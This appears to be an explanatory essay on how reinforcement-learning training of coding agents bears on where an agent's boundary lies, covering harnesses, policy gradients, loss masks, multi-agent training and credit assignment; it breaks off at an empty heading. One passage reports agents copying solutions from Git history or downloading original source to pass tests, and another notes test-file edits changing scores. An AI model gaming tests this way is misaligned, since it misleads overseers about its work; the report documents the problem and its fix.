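# The unit that training optimizes as the boundary of an AI agent

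## The question and the parts of a trained agent

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software sends the model instructions, executes the commands it writes and returns the output. Developers can train the model on the kind of work they want from it through reinforcement learning, in which they let it attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the network to make the behaviour that led to better scores more likely.

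It is not obvious where the agent ends in such an arrangement. Opening a file takes both the network, which chooses the file, and the software, which opens it. A notes file from last week's session may also influence today's work. One proposal, the training criterion, is that an agent's boundary is the boundary of what its training optimizes. This is attractive because a system presumably gets much of whatever aims it has from training, and anyone with the code can inspect the training procedure. But "what training optimizes" has several possible meanings, which are easiest to see by following a single training step.

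### One bug, from report to changed weights

A user reports that the date parser in a Python library crashes on an empty string. A coding agent receives the report and a copy of the repository. The model searches for the parser, reads the file, edits a function, runs some tests and submits a patch. Tests that the model has never seen then grade the patch.

Real training runs look much like this. *FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a small coding model. The agent works in a container, an isolated copy of a machine, that holds a Python repository. It is given only the text of the issue, along with tools to read, write, edit and find files and an unrestricted command line.

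The model consists of its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, written θ. The weights determine a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. A context is the text that the model receives in one call, and an action is what it writes in reply, usually ending in a tool command. The harness is everything around the model that builds the context, runs the tools and controls the loop. Some authors call part or all of it the scaffold. Separate software, called the evaluation harness, grades the patch. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes the two harnesses by when they act, the agent's harness during the task and the evaluation harness afterwards.

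*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training step for coding agents that run inside existing harnesses. The step begins with a task, which consists of a problem statement, a repository, and a verifier, the program that will run the hidden tests. The harness turns the current state of the repository and the conversation into a context. The policy produces text, the harness executes the tool command in it, the state changes, and the cycle repeats until the policy submits. The trajectory is the full record of contexts, actions and observations.

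An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward for one update. In the example, it runs from the bug report to the submitted patch. An episode can be longer than any text the model sees at once. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), one bug-fixing episode can span several context windows, and the repository persists while the harness replaces the messages.

The next part is the reward, the number that training assigns to the attempt. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the grading software opens a fresh container, resets the repository to its original state, applies the model's patch, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every test that used to fail now passes and every test that used to pass still does. Otherwise it is 0. If the container never started or the model was unreachable, the attempt is excluded from training instead of being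 counted as a failure.

A single reward of 0 or 1 is weak evidence of whether an attempt was good for that particular bug, so the trainer runs several attempts at the same bug and compares them. This comparison is the core of GRPO, a widely used training method, and Du and colleagues use it in a close relative of GRPO. If two of eight attempts at the date-parser bug pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is about 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. The trainer then shifts the weights to make the actions in the successful trajectories more probable and those in the failed ones less so, in proportion to the advantage (the policy gradient). If all eight attempts had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero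 and the model would have learned nothing from that bug.

A training step changes the weights slightly and leaves the harness, the tools and the tests unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) therefore treats the boundary with the harness as a "training-frozen interface".

### Three readings of the training criterion

One could say the step optimized the thing it changed, the thing whose average score it raised, or the thing that produced the scored result.

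The weights are the natural choice for someone who wants the agent to be the part that training physically changes and developers reuse across products. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) distinguishes engineering work that improves the model, which updates the weights θ, from work that improves the harness, which leaves them unchanged.

Someone who starts from the objective that training maximizes has reason to identify the agent with the policy over whole trajectories, because that objective is an average over complete attempts. Training makes a search command on turn 2 more or less likely depending on whether the patch on turn 30 worked. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the objective in this form and describe language models as "learnable policies" inside loops of sequential decisions.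 On this reading, the agent is how the weights behave over an episode, so a file of weights on a disk is not an agent by itself.

Someone who looks at what the tests evaluate would choose the graded system of model, harness and tools as the agent, because the tests run on the final repository and all of those parts helped produce it.

A small change to the example makes the difference between the readings clear. Suppose the harness cuts off every file after 200 lines, and the faulty function starts at line 300. In six attempts the model never finds the function. In the other two it happens to print the rest of the file from the command line, sees the function and repairs it. Training then makes the model more likely to print files this way. The six zeros were results of the whole system, since the same weights would probably have passed more often with a better file viewer. But training changed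 only the weights, which now compensate for a flaw in the untrained harness. The model learned a habit that increases reward over an episode in this harness but may be useless in another.

### Two uses of one word

Part of the confusion over the word "agent" is older than language models. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives two current senses of the word. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. Among people who build language-model products, an agent is a model plus everything around it that lets it act.

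The slogan for the second sense is "agent = model + harness". Trivedy (2026) puts it bluntly in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, written for the software company LangChain, as "If you're not the model, you're the harness." Liu calls the equation the most popular definition of an agent and fairly notes that it defines one term by two undefined ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses both senses. Its opening chapter gives the equation, and a later chapter describes the reinforcement-learning loop, in which a language model can either compute the agent's policy or be part of the environment and compute the rewards.

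The two senses of "agent" differ on whether the agent includes the harness. Du and colleagues treat the harness as part of the environment and optimize only the policy, while Trivedy defines it as everything in the agent except the model. Both senses are acceptable, but repeating a training paper's finding about a policy as a claim about a product, or the reverse, can mislead readers. "Policy" also has two meanings. Hugging Face uses it for behaviour that depends on the prompts, tools and memory as well as the weights, whereas in the training objective it is only the rule that the weights compute.

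The engineering sense does not fix a boundary by itself either. Trivedy counts skills (reusable instruction files) and the file system as parts of the harness, and therefore of the agent. Trivedy admits there are many messy ways to make the split, but defends this one as the cleanest for design work. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) also defines an agent as a model and a harness, but places memory and installed skills outside it, as things the agent may read or modify. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harness engineering, describes the harness as a "cognitive environment", which is close to the reinforcement-learning picture.

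### Sutton and Barto's rule

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* gives the general rule that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's control, regardless of what the agent knows about its environment. It usually falls inside the body, so a robot's motors and sensors count as environment, as do a person's muscles. The computation of reward is always outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

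The rule works well for a fixed harness. The model can ask for a file, but it cannot change how the harness searches or how many lines it returns, so the harness is part of the environment, as Du and colleagues say. The hidden tests are also part of the environment, but the designers have to ensure that the agent cannot alter them. In *FrogNano*, the grading software discards the agent's changes to test files before it applies the hidden tests, but the audit instructions still warn that edits to test files outside the hidden set can change the score.

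Many harnesses are not fixed, though. Trivedy describes a common arrangement in which the harness loads a notes file into the context at the start of each session, and the agent can edit that file. After repairing the date parser, the model might add a note that the date tests only work with the clock set to UTC. That note will be in the model's context when the next session starts. Is the file part of the agent?

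The rule puts what the agent cannot change outside the agent, but it does not put everything else inside. The model can write anything in the file, which suggests that the file is part of the agent, but it can also write anything in the date parser, and nobody counts the user's library as part of the agent. "Arbitrarily" is also hard to apply, because the model controls the words in the file while the harness controls whether they load and where they appear, unless the model can edit the harness's code from the command line.

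A worse problem is that the rule is circular, because applying it requires first deciding what the agent is. An edit to the notes file changes something outside the agent if the agent is the policy, but it changes the agent itself if the agent is the model and harness together. Taken literally, the rule even excludes the weights, because a model cannot set them during an attempt, unless the learning procedure counts as part of the agent.

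Sutton and Barto say that the boundary can go in different places for different purposes, and that choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes it. This is close to saying that agency depends on the frame of description. Their advice is good for someone setting up a learning problem, but it is little help to someone who has a finished coding agent and wants to know where its boundary is.

### What depends on the answer

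Where we draw the agent's boundary affects whose goals a description is about. Suppose the coding agent goes back to the bug after every failed test. Its persistence may come from its harness. Trivedy describes a harness pattern, the "Ralph Loop", that intercepts the model's attempt to stop and supplies the original prompt again in a clean context. With that loop running, the persistence in trying to make the tests pass belongs to the system, and the weights may have no such tendency. The difference matters because an engineer can easily delete the loop, while a tendency in the weights would carry over to every product that uses the model.

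The boundary also determines what a test result measures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* tells developers that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Du and colleagues report that, before any training, the same model solved 64.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in the OpenHands SDK harness, 62.4% in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenCode. The difference between the first two could be chance, but the 6.8-point gap between OpenHands and OpenCode is within the range of the gains from training, which were 5.8 to 9.4 points. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, conclude from similar evidence that nobody can credit a benchmark score to the weights alone. Their own unit of analysis also includes the environment and the user who delegates the task. In *The Anatomy of Harness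 Engineering*, a post on Google's developer blog, the engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who see a composite score move by a few points and cannot say why.

The choice of boundary also affects what needs to be evaluated again when someone replaces a part. If the agent is the weights, a new harness does not change the agent, and an earlier safety evaluation would seem to carry over. If the agent is the graded system, a new file viewer makes a new agent, which has to be evaluated from scratch. Doing this for every change would be expensive, because a harness is, as Liu notes, cheaper and faster to revise than a model, and so likely to change more often. The policy reading requires a new evaluation only when the new harness produces contexts unlike those of training. For the date-parser agent, a new colour scheme in the terminal is unlikely to do this, but a new editing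 tool might. Trivedy reports that models trained with a particular harness in the loop can get worse when the logic of a tool changes.

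## What gradient descent changes and what it treats as environment

A training step changes only the weights, which is an obvious reason to call them the agent. But the harness, the tools and the tests are also part of the attempts used to compute that step, and the policy gradient shows exactly how they affect the result.

### The policy gradient, step by step

In an attempt at the date-parser bug, call the successive contexts c₁, c₂ and so on, and the model's actions a₁, a₂ and so on, up to the action aₙ that submits the patch. The probability of the whole trajectory τ is the product of the probabilities of these events:

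P(τ; θ) = H(c₁) · π(a₁ | c₁; θ) · H(c₂ | c₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | c₂; θ) · … · π(aₙ | cₙ; θ)

Here π is the policy, and H is the probability of what the harness, the tools and the repository do between model calls, given everything that has happened so far. For a coding agent, most H factors are 1, because reading an unchanged file twice returns the same text. The factor is smaller for a flaky test or a live web search. The weights θ appear in every π factor and in no H factor.

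Training tries to raise the expected reward J(θ), which is the reward R(τ) of each possible trajectory weighted by that trajectory's probability:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) · R(τ)

To do this the trainer needs the gradient ∇J, a list of how much J would change for a small change in each weight. The trainer can't differentiate J directly, because J depends on how the repository would react to every command the model might give, and nobody has a formula for that. Hugging Face's *Diving deeper into policy-gradient methods*, a page from its online course, describes this problem and gives the policy gradient theorem as the solution.

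The proof is short. The derivative of a positive quantity equals the quantity times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) · R(τ) · ∇log P(τ; θ)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log P(τ; θ) splits into a log H term for each response of the harness and tools and a log π term for each action. No H factor contains θ, so the gradient of every log H term is zero. Only the model's own terms remain:

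∇J(θ) = average over trajectories of R(τ) · [∇log π(a₁ | c₁; θ) + … + ∇log π(aₙ | cₙ; θ)]

The trainer can estimate this average by running some attempts. This requires running the harness and tools, but not computing the probabilities in H. GRPO replaces R(τ) with the advantage and limits the size of each update, but it keeps this structure.

H has dropped out of the bracket, but it still affects the average by determining which contexts the model receives and, through the final state of the repository, which reward multiplies the bracket. A harness can influence how training changes the weights only in these two ways.

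The same text can fall on both sides of the split between π and H. Suppose the harness asks the model to summarize a long session and then starts a fresh context with the summary. The summary is an action in the call that produced it and part of the context in every later call. Training can reinforce how the model writes the summary, but treats it as a given when the model reads it later.

### The loss mask

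Training software often stores an attempt as one string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Model text and tool output alternate in the string, and the model can compute a probability for any token, including those it didn't write. But the derivation covers only the tokens the model chose. To exclude the rest, the trainer multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the matching entry in the loss mask, a second list of the same length.

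| Text in the date-parser attempt | Source | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and bug report | Harness | 0 |
| Command that searches for the parser | Model | 1 |
| List of matching files | Tool | 0 |
| Edit to the function | Model | 1 |
| Output of the test run | Tool | 0 |
| Command that submits the patch | Model | 1 |

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine, which it treats as part of the environment. It writes the mask into the objectives of GRPO and of PPO, an older policy-gradient method that uses a second network to estimate the baseline. The model can still read masked text. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, keeps the returned rows in the context for later turns, although they add nothing to the objective. *RL Algorithms for Agents*, from the documentation of the rLLM training library, lists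 this kind of masking as the library's method for agents that keep their whole history in one context.

Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would make the model more likely to write the file list and test output itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls the result "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning" and advises programmers to make the code stop if the mask is missing or all zeros.

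Jin and colleagues measured the damage by training the same models with and without the mask and testing them on seven sets of questions. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 43.1% correct with the mask and 34.3% without it, and the mask helped on all seven sets. A model with 3 billion weights averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it, though the unmasked version did slightly better on two of the sets. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a smaller gap, 36.1% against 34.5%, for a different 3-billion-weight model trained with a simulated search engine.

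Developers also use the mask where the derivation gives no reason for it. In *SSRL* (2025), the model has no search engine and writes the "search results" from its own memory. Those tokens come from π, so the true gradient includes them, but masking them improved performance. The mask in this case is a choice about which of the model's own tokens to train with the reward.

More recent work separates rewarding tool output from predicting it, which an unmasked policy gradient combines. *ECHO* (2026) applies the policy gradient only to action tokens and adds a separate loss, independent of reward, for predicting terminal output. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) move the prediction earlier, to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate recorded attempts. They trained one copy of a model on the commands in 50,000 terminal sessions and another on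 both the commands and the outputs. They then trained both copies with the same masked GRPO procedure.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the 4-billion-weight model that had learned to predict outputs succeeded in 7.2% of single attempts, against 5.6% for the other copy. With 8 billion weights, learning to predict outputs lowered single-attempt success from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. Both 8-billion differences are a little under two standard errors, so either could be due to chance.

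A side finding is more relevant to the boundary. The copies trained on commands alone became worse at predicting terminal output than the model they started from, while the others improved. The terminal is part of the environment in both cases, but the weights may or may not contain a usable representation of how it behaves. The mask separates action tokens from observation tokens, but it doesn't restrict the weights to representing only actions.

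### A harness that runs the tests

How far can a part that never receives an update shape what the weights learn? A small calculation gives a surprisingly strong answer.

Suppose that just before submitting its patch, the coding agent either runs the tests or skips them. A single number in the model, the logit z, sets the probability p of running them through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start z = 0, so p = 0.5. Attempts that run the tests succeed with probability 0.8, because the model catches some of its mistakes, and attempts that skip them succeed with probability 0.4. The expected reward is

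J = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p

The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the gradient of J is p(1 − p) × 0.4 = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

The policy-gradient formula gives the same number. The gradient of log π is 1 − p = 0.5 for running the tests and −p = −0.5 for skipping them. The model runs the tests in half of the attempts, which contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average. The other half contribute 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 on average. The mean is 0.1, so training raises z until the model almost always runs the tests.

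Now suppose a developer changes the harness so that it runs the tests itself whenever the model tries to submit, and returns any failures for the model to fix. The success rate is then 0.8 whatever the model chooses. The two contributions become 0.4 and −0.4, so the expected gradient is 0. Random variation in individual batches will still move z up or down, but not in a consistent direction.

In general, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference that the model's choice makes to the success rate, and the harness sets that difference. If the automatic tests ran in only half of the attempts, the difference would shrink to 0.2 and the gradient to 0.05. If they always ran, and a second run by the model used up time and lowered the success rate to 0.76, the gradient would be 0.25 × (−0.04) = −0.01, and training would teach the model not to run the tests.

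So a few lines of code that gradient descent never changes determine whether the weights acquire a habit of testing, no habit, or a habit of avoiding tests. These outcomes can't be distinguished by score alone, since a model that has learned to test scores about 0.8 in the plain harness, and a model that has learned nothing scores 0.8 in the automatic one. The difference appears only if someone removes the automatic tests, because the second model never learned to run its own and scores 0.6 without them.

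Training changes only the weights, but part of the competence that the reward measured is in the harness. The harness already provided that part, so the weights did not learn it. This weakens one argument for treating the weights as the agent, which is that whatever training produced must be in the part that training changed.

### Frozen sub-agents

Many systems now divide a task among several model runs. To fix a bug in a library's date parser, an orchestrator might start one sub-agent to find every call to the parser in the library and another to write a failing test. Each works in its own context and returns a short report. The developers have to decide whether training should treat these reports as actions to reinforce or as observations.

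Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, chose to treat the sub-agents' outputs as observations. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a swarm in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents and gives them subtasks to do in parallel. The trainer updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved earlier in training, and the objective leaves out everything they do. In the notation above, they are inside H. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a page for users, compares the arrangement to a football team in which only the coach is trained.

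The Kimi team froze the sub-agents for two reasons. First, credit is hard to assign, because a sub-agent can fail even when the final answer is right, or work well even when the answer is wrong. Second, training is unstable when all the parts change at once. Freezing the sub-agents lets the orchestrator learn to coordinate workers whose ability stays the same. The orchestrator still tended to do everything itself, so the team added temporary rewards for creating sub-agents and for subtasks that the sub-agents finished, and reduced both to zero during training.

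On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and K2.5 working as a single agent scored 60.6%. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the scores were 79.0% and 72.7%, and the swarm reached a given score in between a third and less than a quarter of the single agent's time. These are large gains from using a swarm, but neither comparison includes a swarm with trained sub-agents, so they do not show that freezing the sub-agents was better than training them. Moonshot has kept the method, which Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page names as the basis of a product that now runs on the later K3 model with up to 300 sub-agents.

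Running the sub-agents on a fixed checkpoint keeps the derivation exact. The H terms vanished from the gradient because they did not depend on θ, and this still holds with a saved copy because its weights are constants. If the sub-agents ran on the weights being trained, their responses would depend on θ, and masking them would discard part of the gradient.

The drawback of freezing the sub-agents is that after training, the orchestrator manages different workers from the ones it was trained with, because K2.5's sub-agents at test time are themselves based on K2.5. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *From Delegation to Coordination*, and add that freezing prevents the two roles from adapting to each other, so sub-agents never learn to write the reports the orchestrator needs.

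### Training every role

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains both roles and gives each its own weights, because planning and searching involve such different text that one network may do both less well. Training updates the main agent's weights, θ_M, according to the quality of the final answer. It updates the sub-agent's weights, θ_S, according to a mixture of that quality, correct formatting and a language model's judgement of the subtask. The two models train on separate servers and share only the rewards, through a database.

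Nothing more needs to pass between them because each model's gradient contains none of the other's terms. A trajectory's probability now has some factors that depend on the main agent's parameters, θ_M, and some that depend on the sub-agent's, θ_S. Taking the gradient with respect to one set removes the factors that depend only on the other. Each model is therefore part of the other's environment, although both learn from the same final answer. If we drew the agent's boundary around what gradient descent updates, there would be two agents here, or one agent in two disconnected pieces.

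Hong and colleagues compared their method directly with freezing the sub-agents. On three benchmarks of web research and general assistance, it consistently beat both a version with frozen sub-agents and a single trained agent. They also report that training was more stable, the opposite of what the Kimi team feared. This is the best evidence here against freezing, but it comes from a much simpler system, with one main agent and one kind of sub-agent. Hong and colleagues also judged each subtask separately, which eased the credit problem that led the Kimi team to freeze its sub-agents.

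Wu and colleagues also train every role, but with one set of weights. The same policy plans, searches, checks each sub-agent's report and checks the final answer, with different instructions and context for each role. All the planning and searching in an attempt contributes to the same update. To avoid rewarding a misleading report just because the team succeeded, a judge model decides during training which reports may share in the team's credit. On BrowseComp, this method scored 2.49 percentage points higher than joint training that credited every sub-agent equally with the team's result. It also needed 24.5% fewer steps on the critical path, which counts the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each delegation. Because both figures compare ways of dividing credit in joint training, they don't measure the gain over frozen sub-agents.

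*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) extends the shared design by training a model to hand subtasks to new instances of itself, which can delegate in turn. The paper reports that such agents can handle tasks too long for a single context window and tasks much harder than those they trained on. Every instance runs on θ, so the sum in the gradient must include the extra terms for the other instances' actions.

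### Shared or separate weights

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training a single policy for all roles with training a separate policy for each type of role. The experiments covered mathematics and programming problems, three model sizes and three arrangements of models. In the first arrangement, a generator wrote answers and an evaluator could send them back. In the second, three voters answered and an aggregator chose or combined their answers. In the third, an orchestrator made a plan, three workers followed it and a synthesizer wrote the result.

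Separate policies learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, partly because the trainer averaged the loss over the tokens of each output. On the mathematics problems, this gave roles that wrote short verdicts a disproportionate share of the common update, and roles that wrote long solutions learned slowly. After the roles were reweighted in one of the shared runs, it learned almost as fast as the separate policies and peaked at about the same level. Its accuracy also fell later in training, which was the separate policies' main weakness.

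Their comparison with ordinary training is stronger evidence against training roles at all. They trained a model alone on the same problems, then used it in every role without further training. It matched or beat the trained voting and orchestrator systems. Only the generator and evaluator trained with separate policies did better, in five of the six combinations of subject and model size. In that system, the evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn, a joint strategy that the model trained alone did not learn.

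Even in that case, a fixed rule that returned every unfinished answer worked as well, within the noise, as the trained evaluator at the two larger sizes. A line of ordinary code could do the job of one set of trained weights, much as the automatic tests did in the coding example. Zeng and colleagues used small models, trained each system once and gave the models no tools, so the pattern may not hold for large coding agents.

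### How good a boundary the weights make

The case for drawing the agent's boundary around the weights is strongest when one set of weights fills several roles. In Wu and colleagues' system, an update prompted by a good search report also changes the planner and the checkers. In Zeng and colleagues' runs with shared weights, the roles competed for the same update, which cannot happen with separate policies. A trained tendency might therefore turn up in any role or product that uses the same weights.

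Taken literally, however, "whatever gradient descent updates" gives a strange boundary when only part of a network is trained. Zeng and colleagues froze their base models and trained only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the network. By the literal rule, the adapter is the agent, and the rest of the network, which does most of the computing, is environment. A defender can reply that the agent is the whole network containing the updated weights. That is sensible, but it allows parts that aren't updated to belong to the agent, and people who want to include the harness can use the same argument.

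Training changes the weights but evaluates the policy they produce. The objective J depends on θ only through the policy's probabilities, so it does not single out the weights either. Reordering the units in one layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the file of weights but leaves the behaviour, and therefore the expected reward, exactly the same.

Weights also do nothing until software runs them. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, and treats training the model as one way to improve the agent, alongside changing the harness or changing both. Under this definition, gradient descent updates only part of the agent.

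A running model's behavior depends on the role the harness gives it. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system, the harness replaces a sub-agent's instructions and tools at each assignment, so the same process can browse the web in one task and act as a reviewer in the next. Roles that share weights do not necessarily learn together. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one policy to divide tasks, solve them and evaluate the solutions, and reports evidence that each ability needs its own training signal.

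Whether an engineer should count agents by weights or by runs depends on the task. Wu and colleagues' checkers run on the same weights as the sub-agents whose reports they check, so this is an agent reviewing its own work if we count by weights, but one agent reviewing another if we count by runs. Counting by weights is the safer starting point here, because a blind spot in the weights is likely to affect both the writer and the checker. But it is useless for deciding how many runs may edit a repository at once, since 300 sub-agents with the same weights can make 300 conflicting edits.

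The frozen sub-agents in K2.5's training ran on earlier weights than the orchestrator. If an agent is an exact set of weights, the sub-agents were different agents from the orchestrator, and each training step replaced the orchestrator with a new agent instead of improving it. Defining the agent as a lineage, a series of weights in which each set is produced by updating the one before, avoids this problem. But if someone copies the weights and trains the copy on something else, the lineage splits, and gradient descent provides no basis for calling either branch the original.

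## What the reward scores

Training changes the weights, but the tests score only the final patch. A patch that the model worked out by reading the date parser gets the same reward as an identical patch that it copied.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training framework from Microsoft, reports that coding agents searched the Git history for the commit with the correct solution, or downloaded the original source code with pip, wget or a Python script. Copied code passes the tests as well as original work does, so the researchers hid the Git directory and blocked most network access.

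The final repository is also a joint product of the model, the harness and the tools. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training system from NVIDIA, reports that before training, its 4-billion-weight model solved 34.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the Qwen Code harness but only 3.8% in the Codex harness, whose tool formats were unfamiliar to it. The tests reduce this joint result to one number. The trainer can apply that number only to the tokens the model wrote, because the loss mask removes the rest.

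### From one number to thousands of tokens

GRPO makes this step in the simplest way. Written as a formula, the advantage of attempt i in a group with rewards R₁ to Rₙ is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token that the model wrote in attempt i gets the same Aᵢ. In the date-parser example, a token in a successful attempt gets about +1.7, whether it belongs to the command that found the bug or to a pointless directory listing.

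Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of the reward each part of an attempt deserves. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, cites a software-repair setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns (complete replies from the model) and 131,000 tokens. If an attempt that long gets a single reward and fails because of one wrong command on turn 3, the dozens of sensible commands after it get the same penalty.

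Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show what an attempt's advantage contains from the point of view of a single turn. Let μ be the average reward over all attempts, V the chance of success just before the turn, and Q the chance just after the model has chosen its action. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation,

R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ)

Only the middle term measures the turn itself. The last term depends on what happened before it and the first on what happened afterwards.

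Suppose a quarter of all attempts at the date-parser bug succeed. In one attempt, the model has found the faulty function by turn 12, which raises its chance of success to 0.6. It then makes a careless edit that lowers the chance to 0.3, but later notices the mistake, and the tests pass. The attempt's advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is the sum of 0.35 for the progress before the edit, −0.3 for the edit and 0.7 for the recovery. The edit is credited with the full 0.75 instead of its own −0.3, so this attempt makes the careless edit more likely.

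Such errors cancel over many attempts in the plain policy gradient, because attempts with the careless edit fail more often than attempts without it. Credit assigned to the whole trajectory is therefore right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the number of turns.

Trainers can reduce the noise by assigning credit to smaller units. PPO usually assigns it to each token. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the text so far, and a token's credit depends on how that prediction changes once the token is added. Other methods assign credit to whole turns. *TRACE* (2026) splits each attempt wherever the agent calls a tool, because only a complete call gets a response from outside the model and changes the information available to the agent.

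RTPO copies the environment at the start of a turn, lets the model continue from there several times and compares the results, so it doesn't rely on a critic. All the continuations share the same V, so luck in earlier turns doesn't affect the comparison. Li and colleagues report improvements of 21.5% over methods with trajectory-level credit and 10.8% over methods with turn-level credit.

This requires restoring the container in the middle of an attempt. Zhang proves that a text log is no substitute, using two imaginary worlds that produce identical records of text, actions and rewards. The action helps in one world and does harm in the other, because the outcome depends on something the text leaves out. A critic with only the text can still predict rewards well, but its predictions do not establish which turn caused the success.

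### Matching the unit of optimization to the unit of reward

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a well-known argument that training should work with larger units. The team developed the method, GSPO, for Alibaba's Qwen models.

The argument concerns a correction for stale data. Trainers usually split a large batch of attempts into parts and update the weights after each part, so by the second update the remaining attempts come from slightly older weights. To correct for this, the trainer multiplies each contribution to the update by an importance ratio, which is the probability of the text under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. If the ratio moves too far from 1 in the direction the update favours, clipping removes the contribution.

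GRPO computes a separate ratio for every token. Zheng and colleagues object that importance ratios correct a mismatch only when averaged over many samples, and training data contain just one sampled token at each position. The token ratios then mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses and, in their experience, can ruin a model beyond repair. They conclude that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Since the reward belongs to the whole response y, GSPO gives y a single ratio:

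s = [π(y | x; θ) / π(y | x; θ′)]^(1/|y|)

Here x is the task, θ′ is the older weights and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. If four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1 and 1, GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, while GSPO weights all four by the fourth root of the ratios' product, about 1.05.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with a 30-billion-weight model, GSPO trained stably and scored higher than GRPO for the same amount of computing. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, which suggests that much of GRPO's training signal was noise. But the benchmarks were competition mathematics and programming problems, where the whole response is a single turn, so the results cannot show whether the response or the turn is the right unit for a bug fix with 64 turns. The paper also offers a variant for multi-turn training that keeps the ratio for the whole sequence but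 lets each token have its own advantage.

Later papers mostly argue for using the turn as the unit. Kong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-R1*, object that GSPO's single ratio for a whole interaction hides the separate decisions in it, so they compute a ratio for each turn. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also apply GSPO's ratio to single turns. They describe a search agent trained with token-level PPO whose share of valid tool calls collapsed after about 250 steps, and whose success rate then collapsed too. They found that changing the unit was not enough, so they also added a mechanism that damps unreliable updates.

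*ACLArena* (2026) still trains agents on long tasks with GSPO, which applies the importance-sampling correction to the whole sequence rather than to each turn. It gives the original reason for using GSPO, that it aligns the correction with the reward.

This debate confuses which unit gets its own correction with which unit gets its own credit. GRPO, GSPO and Kong and colleagues' method differ only in the correction. All three give every token in an attempt the same advantage, so none would have given the careless edit different credit from the rest of its attempt.

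Two recent methods change the credit as well. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a critic's predictions in 2,048 attempts by a search agent. In the median attempt, 89.5% of the variation in those predictions was between turns rather than within them. This describes what one critic learned, not necessarily where the credit belongs, but it is a good reason to start from turns. The method gives each turn an advantage, then adjusts it for individual tokens without changing the turn's average. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same design. In its tests on simulated household tasks and online shopping, agents succeeded more often with combined turn-level and token-level credit than with either alone.

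A short lemma in Ren and colleagues' paper matters more for the agent's boundary than any of these scores. It proves that describing an attempt as a series of turns or as a series of tokens gives the same expected reward, as long as the reward and stopping rules are the same and later rewards are not discounted. The level at which credit is assigned affects how reliably training raises the objective J, but J is still an average over complete attempts. A token-level update is therefore not evidence that training optimizes tokens. GSPO's principle is advice about how to estimate a gradient and does not establish what the agent is.

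### Training through the deployed harness

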